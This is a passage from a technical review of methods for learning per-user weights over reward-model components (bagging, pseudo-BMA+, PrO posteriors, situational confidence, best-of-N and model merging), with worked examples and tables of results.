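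At η = 2, the ordinary posterior favours the wrong model in about one dataset in 50. Bagging with full-sized resamples gives the better model less than 10% of the weight in fewer than 7 datasets in 100,000. In the two-head example, where η is 0.1√n, the formula implies that after 100 disagreements about 26% of users have over 95% of the weight on head A and 0.4% have over 95% on head B. Without bagging, these shares are 76% and 10%. With bagging, the share with over 95% on head A rises to 64% by 400 disagreements. Bagging slows the collapse and makes confident mistakes rare, but the weight still ends up on the better head and not on the mixture.

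Huggins and Miller simulated regressions with 10 or 20 closely related variables. When the true relationship was curved and the models were straight lines, two pairs of variables could approximate it equally well. With plenty of data, the ordinary posterior put nearly all its weight on one pair or the other, depending on the dataset. Bagging spread the weight over both pairs, most steadily with the smaller resamples. When one of the models was right, bagging with large resamples gave nearly the same answers as ordinary updating, but slightly less extreme.

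They also reconstructed the family tree of 13 whale species under five models of how DNA and proteins evolve. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees with 99% of the posterior probability. The simplest model's set had almost no overlap with any other model's, so anyone using that model would have confidently rejected nearly all the trees the others supported. With bagging, the sets for every pair of models overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. These tests of reproducibility show that bagged probabilities depend less on the particular data and model used, but they don't show that bagged probabilities predict better.

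Huggins and Miller suggest resamples of size N^0.95 by default and N^0.75 when the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful. With ten comparisons, these sizes are about nine and six. The main extra computation in their applications is fitting 100 posteriors instead of one. Frozen reward heads avoid nearly all of this computation because each resample only requires adding up stored losses.

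Bagging also works on a posterior over mixing weights. *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2023) shows that the bagged variance is the average variance of the posterior plus the variance of its mean across resamples. The second term reflects how much the data actually vary, even if the model assumes the wrong amount of variation. In one illustration, the model assumed a standard deviation of 1 when the true value was 5. Five of six ordinary 95% intervals missed the true mean, while all six bagged intervals contained it. When the model is right, however, bagging makes intervals wider than necessary. In large samples, full-sized resamples then double the variance, which widens the intervals by about 41%.

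### Pseudo-BMA+

Yao and colleagues tested a close relative of bagging as a cheaper alternative to stacking. Pseudo-BMA replaces each model's probability for the whole dataset with the product of its leave-one-out probabilities. Pseudo-BMA+ then allows for the fact that the dataset is only a sample. It draws random proportions α₁ to α_n that sum to one, with every such set equally likely, and calculates

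w_k ∝ exp(n Σ_i α_i z_ik),

where z_ik is the logarithm of model k's leave-one-out probability for observation i. The final weights are the average over many draws.

For frozen heads, the leave-one-out probabilities are the ordinary ones, so pseudo-BMA is the same as Bayesian model averaging. Pseudo-BMA+ is then BayesBag with continuous proportions instead of whole-number counts. Like BayesBag, it gives head A a weight of 0.89 after a 7–3 split, and it fails in the same way on unanimous records.

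In Yao and colleagues' 15-variable simulation with no true model on the list, pseudo-BMA+ beat pseudo-BMA at every sample size but did worse than log-score stacking. The gap was smaller in a simulation with three one-variable models and between 4 and 50 observations. In that simulation, stacking and pseudo-BMA+ both did better than fitting a full mixture model, which took about 30 times as long. The mixture model had to estimate each component's parameters together with the weights, which isn't necessary when the heads are frozen. Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, with pseudo-BMA+ as a starting point for its optimizer or as a substitute when computing time is a concern.

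On data about voting in US Senate elections, stacking gave almost no weight to any model containing a particular variable, while pseudo-BMA+ kept some weight on every model. This difference could matter for a large ensemble, which works partly by averaging out the heads' errors.

### Predictively oriented posteriors

Tempering and bagging leave the linear objective in place. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, change it. Ordinary Bayesian updating chooses the distribution Q over candidates that minimizes

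Σ_i (average over Q of the loss on observation i) + KL(Q ‖ prior).

The predictively oriented, or PrO, posterior minimizes

Σ_i (loss of Q's averaged prediction on observation i) + KL(Q ‖ prior).

The only change is that the PrO posterior averages the candidates' predictions before computing the loss. Stacking differs from Bayesian model averaging in the same way. If one candidate is exactly right, no average can improve on it, so the posterior concentrates on that candidate. The posterior stays spread over several candidates, however much data arrives, when all of them are wrong and an average of them predicts better than any single one.

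For a fixed list of reward heads and log loss, this amounts to stacking with a penalty for moving away from equal weights. A 7–3 split gives head A a weight of 0.76. After a single pick, the weight is 0.72, whereas stacking gives 1. With more comparisons, the penalty matters less and the weight approaches the stacking value, which is 0.58 for the 55% user.

The next table compares the remedies after ten disagreements, again by expected log loss on a new disagreement. Equal weights give a loss of 0.693 for every user.

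| How often the user sides with head A | Exponential weighting, log loss | Temperature 4, 0–1 loss | Bagged, log loss | PrO posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (head A fits exactly) | 0.510 | 0.544 | 0.517 | 0.531 |
| 70% | 0.663 | 0.637 | 0.644 | 0.640 |
| 55% | 0.824 | 0.711 | 0.752 | 0.720 |

Bagging loses the least when one head is right, but it also improves the least when neither is. The PrO posterior and temperature 4 give similar results at this stage, although only the PrO posterior continues towards the best mixture. None of these methods beats equal weights for the 55% user.

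The candidates can also be whole sets of mixing weights, which helps with users who switch between reward components. In the three-response example, an ordinary posterior over mixing weights concentrates on equal weights both for the user who switches and for the one who always weighs the components equally. It predicts that both pick A over B 73% of the time, but the user who switches does so only 55% of the time. The PrO posterior would concentrate on equal weights for the user who always weighs the components equally and split between the two single components for the user who switches. Clearly distinguishing the two rates would take perhaps 30 comparisons of this kind.

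McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the PrO posterior predicts strictly better than ordinary or tempered posteriors whenever an average can beat the best single candidate. When the model is right, any disadvantage shrinks towards zero. The theorem gives no guarantee for as few as ten comparisons. The method also lacks the coherence of exponential weighting, since each new observation requires solving the whole problem again.

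Their experiments use much larger samples. On 5,988 putts by professional golfers, they modelled the chance of success as a logistic function of distance. The ordinary posterior concentrated on one curve, while the PrO posterior split between two, which they interpret as a possible sign of two groups of golfers. In a regression on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars, the PrO posterior had lower log loss than the ordinary posterior, and its prediction intervals had far better coverage.

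Computation is the main obstacle. The general algorithm simulates many particles, each a candidate set of parameters, whose movements depend on one another. McLatchie and colleagues say it is demanding, needs careful tuning of several settings, and is infeasible for high-dimensional problems in its basic form. A fixed list of heads avoids nearly all of this. The only unknowns are the K weights and the objective is convex, so a standard solver can find the answer quickly. The particle method is needed only for a distribution over whole sets of mixing weights.

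### What reward personalization has tried

Temperature is the only remedy here with direct evidence on reward components, which comes from HyRe tests comparing five settings. The tests used the same temperature for every dataset and measured accuracy, so they don't show which temperature gives the best probabilities or how it should change as picks accumulate.

The studies behind the other methods test them on regressions, mixture models, evolutionary trees and similar problems, not on reward heads. The closest evidence on resampling comes from the simulations for Bayesian Pairwise Merging, where intervals from resampled maximum-likelihood fits had poor coverage. Those fits were unstable and used no prior, so the poor coverage doesn't rule out bagging a posterior, but it does show that resampling alone can't supply the information missing from ten picks.

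## Users whom no mixture of the components fits

The methods so far learn how much each component counts, so they cannot learn a taste that no component measures. If a user has such a taste, they give weight to whichever components happen to favour the same responses. More feedback then makes the weights more precise but does not correct this error.

### A user who wants cited sources

Suppose head A in the two-head example rewards length and head B rewards formality. As before, every pair contains a longer response and a more formal one, and each head gives a probability of 0.8 to the response it ranks higher. The user cares about neither quality. One response in each pair cites sources, and the user always picks that one. In seven of the first ten pairs, it happens to be the longer one.

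The system therefore records a 7–3 split in favour of length. Each method then gives length the same weight it gave head A for that split, from 0.72 for the posterior mean to 0.996 for exponential weighting. Both heads should get zero weight, but this is impossible when the weights must sum to one.

If the longer response continues to be the one with sources in 70% of comparisons, the posterior over mixing weights narrows around a weight of 0.83 on length. The 90% interval for that weight is 0.37 to 0.97 after ten picks, about 0.70 to 0.94 after 100, and 0.79 to 0.87 after 1,000. In regression, attributing the effect of a missing variable (here, sources) to a correlated one (length) is called omitted-variable bias.

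While the correlation lasts, the weights are useful, with an expected log loss of 0.611 compared with 0.693 for equal weights. If the user moves to a subject where the longer response has the sources only 30% of the time, the loss rises to 0.950. If two responses are equally long and formal, every set of weights gives each a 50% chance of being chosen, although the user's choice is certain.

More comparisons of the same kind can't reveal the mistake. If the sources are placed at random, with a 70% chance of being in the longer response, the user's picks have exactly the same distribution as those of someone who gives length a weight of 0.83. A method that uses only the heads' scores and the picks can't tell these two people apart. Telling them apart requires the text of the responses or comparisons of a different kind.

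### Three pieces of evidence

Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on four datasets of online comments, product reviews, satellite images and wildlife photographs. The datasets come from WILDS, a collection in which the test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. Reweighting the heads did no better than uniform weights on any of them. Lee and colleagues suggest that the differences between training and test data are structural rather than differences in preference, so there may be no combination of the heads that produces the right behaviour.

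That explanation is plausible, but the lack of improvement could have other causes. The heads may have been too similar for reweighting to matter, or uniform weights may already have been close to the best. Comparing uniform weights with the best weights chosen on the test data would help, because a large gap would mean that HyRe had missed a better mixture. These are also classification tasks, with no user whose taste the heads could fail to represent, so they are only an analogy for personalization.

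The test of Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM) comes closer to the problem. Shen, Wu and colleagues included simulated personas whose preferences their reward library doesn't explicitly represent, but they didn't compare these personas as a group with the others. One likely example is a reader of radiology summaries who cares only that "possible" findings stay possible and definite ones stay definite. The library's 29 rewards cover text similarity, clinical content, factual consistency and form, but none specifically measures whether a summary keeps the original degree of certainty.

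The next table shows how often this persona preferred the personalized model to an equal-weight merge, leaving out undecided comparisons. The two libraries contain models trained with different algorithms, RLOO and DPO.

| Library | Comparisons | Certainty persona (%) | Other five personas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 100 | 92.2 | 92.4 to 96.5 |
| RLOO | 500 | 97.1 | 96.4 to 99.2 |
| DPO | 100 | 70.3 | 72.7 to 86.8 |
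| DPO | 500 | 87.1 | 87.2 to 93.4 |

The certainty persona came last in three of the four rows, but only narrowly, and it still gained a great deal. The most likely reason is that other rewards correlated with the missing one. For example, a summary that stays close to the source's wording will usually keep words like "possible" and "probable". The test summaries also came from the same family of models as those used for feedback, so such a correlation was unlikely to change. A missing component seems to do limited harm under these conditions, but a real user's changing requests may not meet them.

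A narrow posterior doesn't show that the library covers the user's tastes either. Shen, Wu and colleagues divided the average posterior standard deviation of the weights by the prior's and compared this ratio with how often each persona preferred the personalized model. Personas with narrower posteriors tended to prefer it more often, but the relation was weak for stories, and each correlation was computed from only six or seven personas. In the example with cited sources, the ratio falls steadily as the user makes more picks.

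*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides a third, less direct piece of evidence. It tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of points that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that addressed those points and another that avoided them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the reward models tested in April 2026, picked the right answer 72.4% to 75.9% of the time, depending on the subject. When given the user's list, it did so 97.8% to 99.1% of the time.

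The benchmark doesn't show whether the gap arises because reward models lack components for personal tastes. In the main test, the models received no information about the user, so even a model that could measure every relevant quality would have had no basis for weighting them. Each user also has only one question, so a system can't learn weights from earlier choices. Stronger models released since April would face the same lack of information.

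The score also reflects factors other than personalization. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to an overlap between personal wishes and general quality. Human raters gave the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.9 or more for the chosen ones. Simple classifiers that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common function words, reached 61% to 65%.

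With the larger of two base models, PAL, which represents a user as a mixture of prototypes, scored 49% to 51% without a user profile and 52% to 57% with one. This version predicted the mixture from the user's past posts instead of learning it from their choices, and its training data came from another source. Its poor scores could therefore be due to badly predicted mixture weights as easily as to missing prototypes.

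### Situational confidence

Robotics researchers have worked on detecting this problem directly. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a person pushes a robot arm to correct its movement, and the robot infers what the person wants. Suppose the person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no measure of its distance from people. The push also moves the arm slightly closer to the table, so a robot using an ordinary learning rule infers that the person wants the arm near the table.

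A later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), develops a general solution called situational confidence. The robot's cost function C_θ is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ. The probability of a human input u is

P(u | θ, β) = exp(−β C_θ(u)) / ∫ exp(−β C_θ(v)) dv,

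where the integral runs over all the inputs v that the person could have given. The number β is an inverse temperature. If β is 0, the person acts at random, and if it is very large, they always choose the input with the lowest cost. Most methods fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the weights:

new belief in (θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) × old belief in (θ, β).

If some set of weights explains the input well, the belief moves to those weights and a high β. If none does, the belief spreads over all the weights at low values of β. The robot can ask for clarification or ignore the input if the most probable β is below a threshold for every set of weights θ. Even without a threshold, the robot learns less from an input that fits badly, because at β = 0 the input is equally probable under all weights and leaves the belief about them unchanged.

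In one example, a robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping a cup near the table, it assigned the highest probability to the right weights at the highest available β. A real person's less exact demonstration also led to the right weights, but at a lower β. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body, for which it had no feature, the robot spread its probability almost evenly over the weights at the lowest values of β.

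For corrections, the robot needs a faster calculation. It works out the smallest push u* that would have changed the known features by the same amount as the actual push u, and estimates

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push. If a person pushes mostly sideways and the arm drops slightly, a much smaller downward push would have done the same, so β̂ is low and the person probably wanted something else. The robot then updates its weights by

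new θ = old θ − α · g · (change in the features),

where α is the step size and g is the probability that the known features explain the push. At g = 1 this is the ordinary learning rule, and at g = 0 the robot learns nothing.

In the 2018 paper, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of a cup. They then calculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list. The estimate was higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting (F(1, 521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). The average difference is clear, but these figures imply that it accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂, so a single push is weak evidence of whether the list lacks that feature. A separate study with people and a real arm found that the method reduced unintended learning.

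For reward heads, the probability of a pick is σ(β Σ_k w_k m_k), where w_k is the weight on head k and m_k is that head's margin. BPM's temperature is 1/β, so a developer could use the posterior over the temperature as a warning signal that no mixture of the heads fits the user.

The signal has limits. It is absent from the first ten picks of the user who wants sources, because a mixture of length and formality explains their 7–3 split perfectly. Suppose the user then compares ten more pairs in which one response is both longer and more formal, and picks that response only five times because the shorter, less formal response has the sources in the other five pairs. The best fit to all twenty picks puts all the weight on length and has a β of 0.29, compared with 1 for someone who follows the heads' probabilities exactly.

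This low β is a justified warning, but it doesn't identify the cause. Someone who cares only about length and follows that preference 60% of the time would leave a very similar record. A user whose choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model can also get a low β. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite error, in which a robot may explain an input fairly well with the features it has and treat a missing feature as slight noise. They expect this to happen more often as the set of hypotheses becomes more expressive, and say that only much more human input can solve it. Their experiments used only a few features.

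Each input also provides less evidence in personalization. Bobu and colleagues compared each demonstration with 1,500 alternative movements, so one demonstration could carry up to about 10.6 bits, whereas a pick can carry at most one.

### What five or ten comparisons can reveal

A simple check on learned weights is to hold back some of the user's picks and see whether the weights predict them better than uniform weights do. With so few picks, the result depends mostly on chance. For the user who sides with head A 70% of the time, even the ideal weights beat uniform weights only 53% of the time on five held-out disagreements and 65% of the time on ten. If the user picked at random, the same weights would still beat uniform weights 19% of the time on five disagreements and 17% of the time on ten.

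The ideal weights' expected advantage would reach two standard errors after about 33 held-out disagreements for a user who sides with head A 80% of the time, 90 for the 70% user and 1,600 for the 55% user. Weights learned from a few picks have a smaller advantage, if any, and would need more disagreements.

A good held-out score doesn't rule out a missing component either. The weights fitted to the user who wants sources will score well as long as sources and length have the same correlation in the held-out pairs. Comparing against uniform weights can show whether personalization helps on this kind of pair, which is useful for deciding whether to keep it, but not why it helps.

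A posterior predictive check tests the fit more directly. The developer draws a set of weights from the posterior, simulates the user's picks on the same pairs, and repeats this many times. If the real record has a feature that is rare in the simulated ones, the model is missing something. The result depends heavily on which feature the developer compares. After the 7–3 split, the simulated records average 6.3 picks for length, so the total number of such picks looks normal.

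Pairs on which all the components agree are much more useful for this purpose. If one response is both longer and more formal, the two-head system predicts that the user will pick it 80% of the time, whatever the weights. A user who wants sources will pick it only half the time if the sources are equally likely to be in either response. The table shows how well counting the choices that contradict the components separates users like this one from users whom some mixture fits.

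| Pairs on which the heads agree | Contradictions needed for a warning | False warnings when the heads fit | Warnings for the user who wants sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 6% | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 3% | 62% |
| 20 | 8 | 3% | 87% |

Even with these well-chosen pairs, half of such users go undetected after five comparisons and more than a third after ten. A stronger dislike is easier to detect. If a user always prefers the shorter and less formal response, five contradictions in a row would have a probability of only 0.03% under the model. But this works only if the scale of the heads' margins is fixed, because a model that inferred the temperature would treat many of the contradictions as noise.

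Large ensembles make the problem worse, because some mixture will probably fit the picks by luck. Suppose a user's picks are unrelated to the K components, and the components' margins are independent and equally likely to favour either response. The chance that some mixture still ranks all n pairs as the user did equals the chance of getting at most K − 1 heads in n + K − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

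| Components | 5 picks | 10 picks | 20 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 50% | 3% |
| 16 | 99% | 89% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

Real reward heads often agree, which lowers these chances. But with ten picks and a varied library, finding a mixture that matches every choice the user made is almost no evidence that the components fit the user.

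Asking a user about the same pair twice can help distinguish noise from a missing component. The Bradley–Terry model treats each answer as an independent random draw, so a user with a 70% chance of picking the longer response gives the same answer twice 58% of the time. That user has a 7% chance of repeating every answer across five pairs, and a 0.4% chance across ten. The user who wants sources repeats every answer, however many pairs there are. Perfect consistency would therefore suggest that the user is choosing based on something in the responses that the components don't measure.

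The test doubles the number of questions, and people may remember their first answers. Leaving time before repeating a question would reduce this effect, and swapping the order of the responses would expose a habit of picking whichever comes first.

### Choosing a response to poor fit

The simplest response is to fall back on the population reward, which may be the uniform average, weights learned from earlier users, or a single reward model trained on everyone. A system can also fall back partially by mixing the personal and population weights in proportion to its confidence in the fit, much as the robot scales its updates by g.

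In the example with cited sources, falling back to equal weights raises expected log loss per comparison by 0.082 if the correlation between length and sources continues, and lowers it by 0.257 if the correlation reverses. Falling back is therefore better if the chance of a reversal is above about one in four. It leaves the user no worse off than someone who gave no feedback, but the system still can't serve the user's actual taste.

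More questions can reveal a poor fit if they are well chosen, but they can't add the missing component. A method that chooses pairs only to learn more about the weights avoids those on which the components have equal margins, even though a missing preference is easiest to notice on those pairs. Asking the user why they chose a response is likely to be more efficient. A reply such as "this one has sources" gives the developer information that no number of picks on the original pairs could provide.

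Once someone has stated the preference, a language model may be able to score it as a new component. Ma and colleagues' results are encouraging, since a model that reached at most 76% accuracy without the user's list was nearly always right with it. They also trained a model to guess the list from a user's history. Its guesses often made reward models more accurate than they were with no user information, whereas adding the raw history made them less accurate.

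Suppose we add a third head that gives a probability of 0.8 to the response that cites sources. After the same ten picks, exponential weighting under log loss puts 98% of the weight on this head. Ten comparisons are therefore enough to identify the right component when it is available, even though they couldn't show that anything was missing before.

A few comparisons from one user are not enough to search a long list of candidate components. With 50 irrelevant components, the chance that at least one agrees with all of the user's picks is 80% after five picks and 5% after ten. Developers can reduce this risk by looking for new components in pooled records from many users, since a preference that is hard to detect in one person may be obvious across several hundred.

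More varied heads may also help. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with conflicting labellers, a more diverse ensemble had a best match closer to a labeller not included in training. They leave adding new heads after training to future work.

The remaining option is to change the language model itself, which removes the limits of a fixed list. Shen, Wu and colleagues compared BPM with two methods of this kind. Inverse Constitutional AI has a language model read the user's comparisons and write principles that explain them, then gives those principles to the equal-weight merged model as instructions. The other method fine-tunes a separate model for each persona with direct preference optimization (DPO). The table shows how often the simulated personas preferred each method's output to BPM's, again leaving out undecided comparisons.

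| Task | Written principles, 100 comparisons (%) | Written principles, 500 (%) | Fine-tuning, 100 (%) | Fine-tuning, 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 25.6 | 11.4 | 62.1 | 42.4 |
| Image captions | 51.8 | 40.5 | 92.1 | 84.0 |
| Short stories | 56.0 | 47.4 | 63.9 | 51.0 |

Fine-tuning beat BPM on every task with 100 comparisons, but this doesn't show that missing components limited BPM, because fine-tuning also avoids any quality lost in merging models. If missing components were the main cause, fine-tuning's lead should grow with more feedback, since reweighting would stop improving while fine-tuning kept learning. The lead shrank instead, though fine-tuning ran for 40 steps with both amounts of feedback, which may have limited what it could learn from the extra data.

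Neither method has been shown to work with five or ten comparisons. In a small synthetic test by Lee and colleagues, reweighting did better than fine-tuning when examples were scarce and worse when they were plentiful. A fine-tuned model can learn that a user wants sources, but ten choices will usually also correlate with many accidental features of the text. With so little feedback, staying close to the population reward and asking the user to explain their choices looks safer than training a new model.

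## How errors in the weights change what the user receives

The user sees only the responses that a system produces with the weights. The system can write N responses and return the one with the highest weighted reward (best-of-N). It can add the weighted reward to the language model's own score for each possible next word (guided decoding). It can average the parameters of several language models, each trained on one component of the reward, using the user's weights as the proportions (merging). Or it can train a language model on the weighted reward. The same error in the weights may have no effect on what the user receives or may determine it, depending on how the available responses differ.

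### When the weights change the choice

In the two-head example, the heads' margins were always the same size, so every weight above 0.5 on head A predicted the same winner. Real margins vary in size. Suppose the first of two responses scores 0.2 higher on component A and 2.0 lower on component B. With weights of 0.98 and 0.02, its margin is 0.98 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 2.0 ≈ +0.16, so the system returns it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the margin is −0.68, so the system returns the second response.

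A weight above 0.91 on A selects the first response, and a lower weight selects the second. After the earlier 7–3 split, exponential weighting puts at least 0.98 on A and picks the first response, while bagging, stacking and the posterior mean all stay below 0.91 and pick the second. For the user who sides with head A 55% of the time, whose best weights are 0.57 and 0.43, the first response is worse by 0.75. When the weights collapse onto one component, a tiny gain on that component can outweigh a large loss on the other.

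If both components score the same response highest, the system returns that response whatever the weights are. Collapse therefore matters most for requests that force a trade-off, such as one between brevity and detail.

### Searching among more candidates

Best-of-N picks the response that scores highest under the system's weights. Part of that score reflects what the user wants, and part reflects the system's mistakes. Both parts increase as the number of candidates grows.

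The table shows this for a user with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The two components' scores are normally distributed across candidates with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.5, so responses that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Each figure is the returned response's average reward under the user's own weights. A randomly chosen response averages 0.

| Weights the system uses | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
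|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (correct) | 0.81 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

If the system collapses onto A, this user loses 0.19 with ten candidates and 0.31 with 100. The system can't detect the loss, because the best of 100 candidates scores 2.43 under its own weights. Searching more candidates still helps this user, but less than it should. With equal weights, this user would lose very little. For a user with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, a system that has collapsed onto A would return responses slightly worse than random ones, and searching more candidates would make them worse still.

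Collapse also removes the reduction in error variance that comes from averaging heads. If the heads' errors are independent and each has variance v, the weighted reward's error has variance v Σ_k w_k², which is v divided by the effective number of heads. With HyRe's effective number of 43 after twenty examples, the variance would be v/43, compared with v for a single head. The errors of real heads are correlated, so the reduction is smaller in practice.

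No weighting can remove an error that all the components share. If every component overrates long responses by an amount b, the weighted reward overrates them by b too, because the weights sum to one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a language model trained optimally on the equal average of reward models drawn independently from some distribution. As the number of reward models grows, the user's true reward from the trained model approaches what training on the distribution's mean reward would give, and the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number. Enlarging the ensemble therefore reduces the errors if the mean is right, but if the mean is biased, it only brings the result closer to that of training on the biased reward.

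Their analysis also covers how hard the system optimizes. Training usually maximizes the expected reward minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, and the best possible result is

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ).

Here π_base is the original model, and a smaller λ allows a larger departure from it. Because the reward is inside the exponential, a smaller λ also magnifies the effect of errors in the reward. In the two-response example with λ = 1, the weights of 0.98 and 0.02 multiply the odds of the first response over the second by 1.2, while the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 multiply the odds of the second over the first by 2. With λ = 0.1, these factors are about 5 and 900.

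Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the loss from an imperfect reward grows exponentially with the error and with 1/λ. The exponential describes how fast the loss can build up, not how large it can get, since the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward. They also show that a developer can estimate the loss without training anything. For each prompt, the gain in a reward r′ from optimal training on a reward r equals the covariance

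Cov(r′, exp(r/λ) / E[exp(r/λ)]),

calculated over responses from the original model. With a simulated user whose true reward is known, r′ would be that reward and r the system's weighted version. About 1,000 responses per prompt were usually enough in their tests, though small values of λ needed more.

In both experiments, on summarization and safety, Best-of-N came close to the highest reward theoretically possible for a given divergence from the original model, while three standard training methods fell well short of it. A method that finds high-reward responses this efficiently will also efficiently find responses that the weighted reward overrates, so it can't make up for bad weights.

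### HyRe's choice of summaries

Lee and colleagues tested HyRe's best-of-N selection on summaries that people had already rated for quality.

| Selection method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 50.0 |
| Uniform weights | 61.4 |
| HyRe, 1 example | 60.0 |
| HyRe, 2 examples | 61.7 |
| HyRe, 4 examples | 62.4 |
| HyRe, 8 examples | 63.1 |
| HyRe, 16 examples | 63.5 |

The untuned ensemble gained 11.4 points over random selection, and tuning on sixteen examples added another 2.1. Tuning on one example made the selection worse, just as it lowered HyRe's accuracy with the smaller reward model. HyRe beat uniform weights only with two or more examples, although Lee and colleagues write that it did so consistently.

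The gains are small but probably real, because the test covered more than 4,000 comparisons. However, the examples came from a dataset's general quality ratings, not from one person with distinctive tastes. The test also used existing summaries, so it doesn't show what happens when a system generates many new candidates and searches for the highest reward.

### Why personalized selection stops improving

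In *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026), a language model wrote up to 30 candidates in a particular user's style, for tasks such as news headlines, paper titles and product reviews, and a reward model picked one. The true score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the text the user had written. With a perfect selector, the score kept improving as candidates were added, and the gain was roughly proportional to √(ln N) for N candidates. On headlines and titles, a reward model shared by all users did no better than random selection. Separate models for each user did worse than the shared one on product reviews.

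Their explanation starts from a formula for the expected true score of the selected response:

U(N) ≈ μ + ρσc√(ln N).

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, ρ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true ones, and c is a constant. Extra candidates don't improve the result if ρ is zero, and they make it worse if ρ is negative.

An average correlation can hide two kinds of failure. For some users, the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything. Zhang and He call this user-level collapse, which is different from weights collapsing onto one component. They count a user as collapsed if the correlation is below 0.1, and write α for the share of such users. For some requests, the reward model ranks the candidates backwards, so the correlation is negative. The share of these requests among the remaining users is β. Across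 all users, ρ is then replaced by an effective correlation,

(1 − α)[(1 − β)ρ₊ − β|ρ₋|],

where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the average correlations on the requests with positive and negative correlations. The table gives the figures for headlines.

| Reward model | Collapsed users, α (%) | Requests ranked backwards, β (%) | Effective correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 33 | 45 | 0.02 |
| One per user, squared-error loss | 20 | 33 | 0.09 |
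| One per user, with predicted variance | 0 | 8 | 0.47 |

The last row is their proposed fix. The reward model predicts a variance s² as well as a score m for each response, and training minimizes

½ log s² + (y − m)²/(2s²),

where y is the true score. When the model can't predict a response's score well, it can raise s², which reduces the influence of that example on m. The logarithm stops it from doing this everywhere. Training also includes a term that helps the model rank the best candidates. Selection then uses only m and ignores the variance.

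With 30 candidate headlines, random selection gave a ROUGE score of about 0.128 and perfect selection gave 0.230. Per-user models trained with squared error reached 0.139, with or without the ranking term. Predicting the variance raised this to 0.156, and adding the ranking term raised it to 0.179. Across the five tasks, the full method closed 51% to 84% of the gap between random and perfect selection.

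The formula predicted the observed scores with an average error of about 3%. That figure is low partly because Zhang and He express the error as a share of the whole score, most of which doesn't depend on selection, and partly because they set the scale for each task from the perfect selector's results. The largest error, 8.8%, was for the shared model on headlines. One likely reason is that the formula uses the correlation over all candidates, whereas selection depends on the highest-scoring ones, where reward models are often less accurate.

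The fix also needs far more data than a new user supplies. Each reward model was trained on scored candidates from one of the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories. When the researchers kept only 10% of each user's training data, the headline score was 0.134 with five candidates and 0.130 with thirty, hardly better than random. They say new users are outside the scope of the method. Developers of a system with learned weights could still check it by measuring the two failure rates on simulated users before choosing how many candidates to generate.

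### Merged models

Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM) uses the posterior mean weights to merge language models. Shen, Wu and colleagues compared this merged model with a uniform merge, leaving out comparisons in which the simulated persona had no clear preference.

| Task | BPM preferred, 100 comparisons (%) | BPM preferred, 500 comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| Image captions | 77.1 | 78.7 |
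| Short stories | 64.3 | 76.1 |

The effects are large, and the merged models improved on the uniform merge with as few as ten comparisons. Leaving out ties makes some of the win rates look more decisive than they are. In a small test, one of the researchers judged captions while following a picture-book persona. The personalized model won 44 times, lost 8 and tied 48, which is a win rate of 84.6% excluding ties.

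The uniform merge may also be a weak opponent on summaries. With 100 comparisons to learn from, BPM won 76.8% of its decided matchups against the base model, which had no reward training. Its rate against the uniform merge was higher, at 91.7%, which suggests that merging 29 models equally made the summaries somewhat worse, although the two rates exclude different ties and so aren't strictly comparable.

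There is better evidence of personalization from six pairs of personas who judged each other's models. In every pair, each persona preferred the model fitted to its own choices. A general improvement in quality couldn't explain this, because both personas would then have preferred the same model. Length alone didn't explain it either. Among stories of similar length, a children's librarian persona preferred its own model in 54 of 55 decided comparisons, while a literary editor persona preferred the librarian's model in only 5 of 49.

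Although maximum-likelihood weights were less stable than BPM's, their models often won.

| Task | Maximum likelihood preferred to BPM, 100 comparisons (%) | 500 comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 71.6 | 56.1 |
| Image captions | 55.3 | 54.6 |
| Short stories | 56.6 | 53.7 |

One plausible reason is that BPM's prior kept its weights too close to uniform. Unstable weights can still produce good output if several components reward the same thing, because moving weight between them hardly affects the responses.

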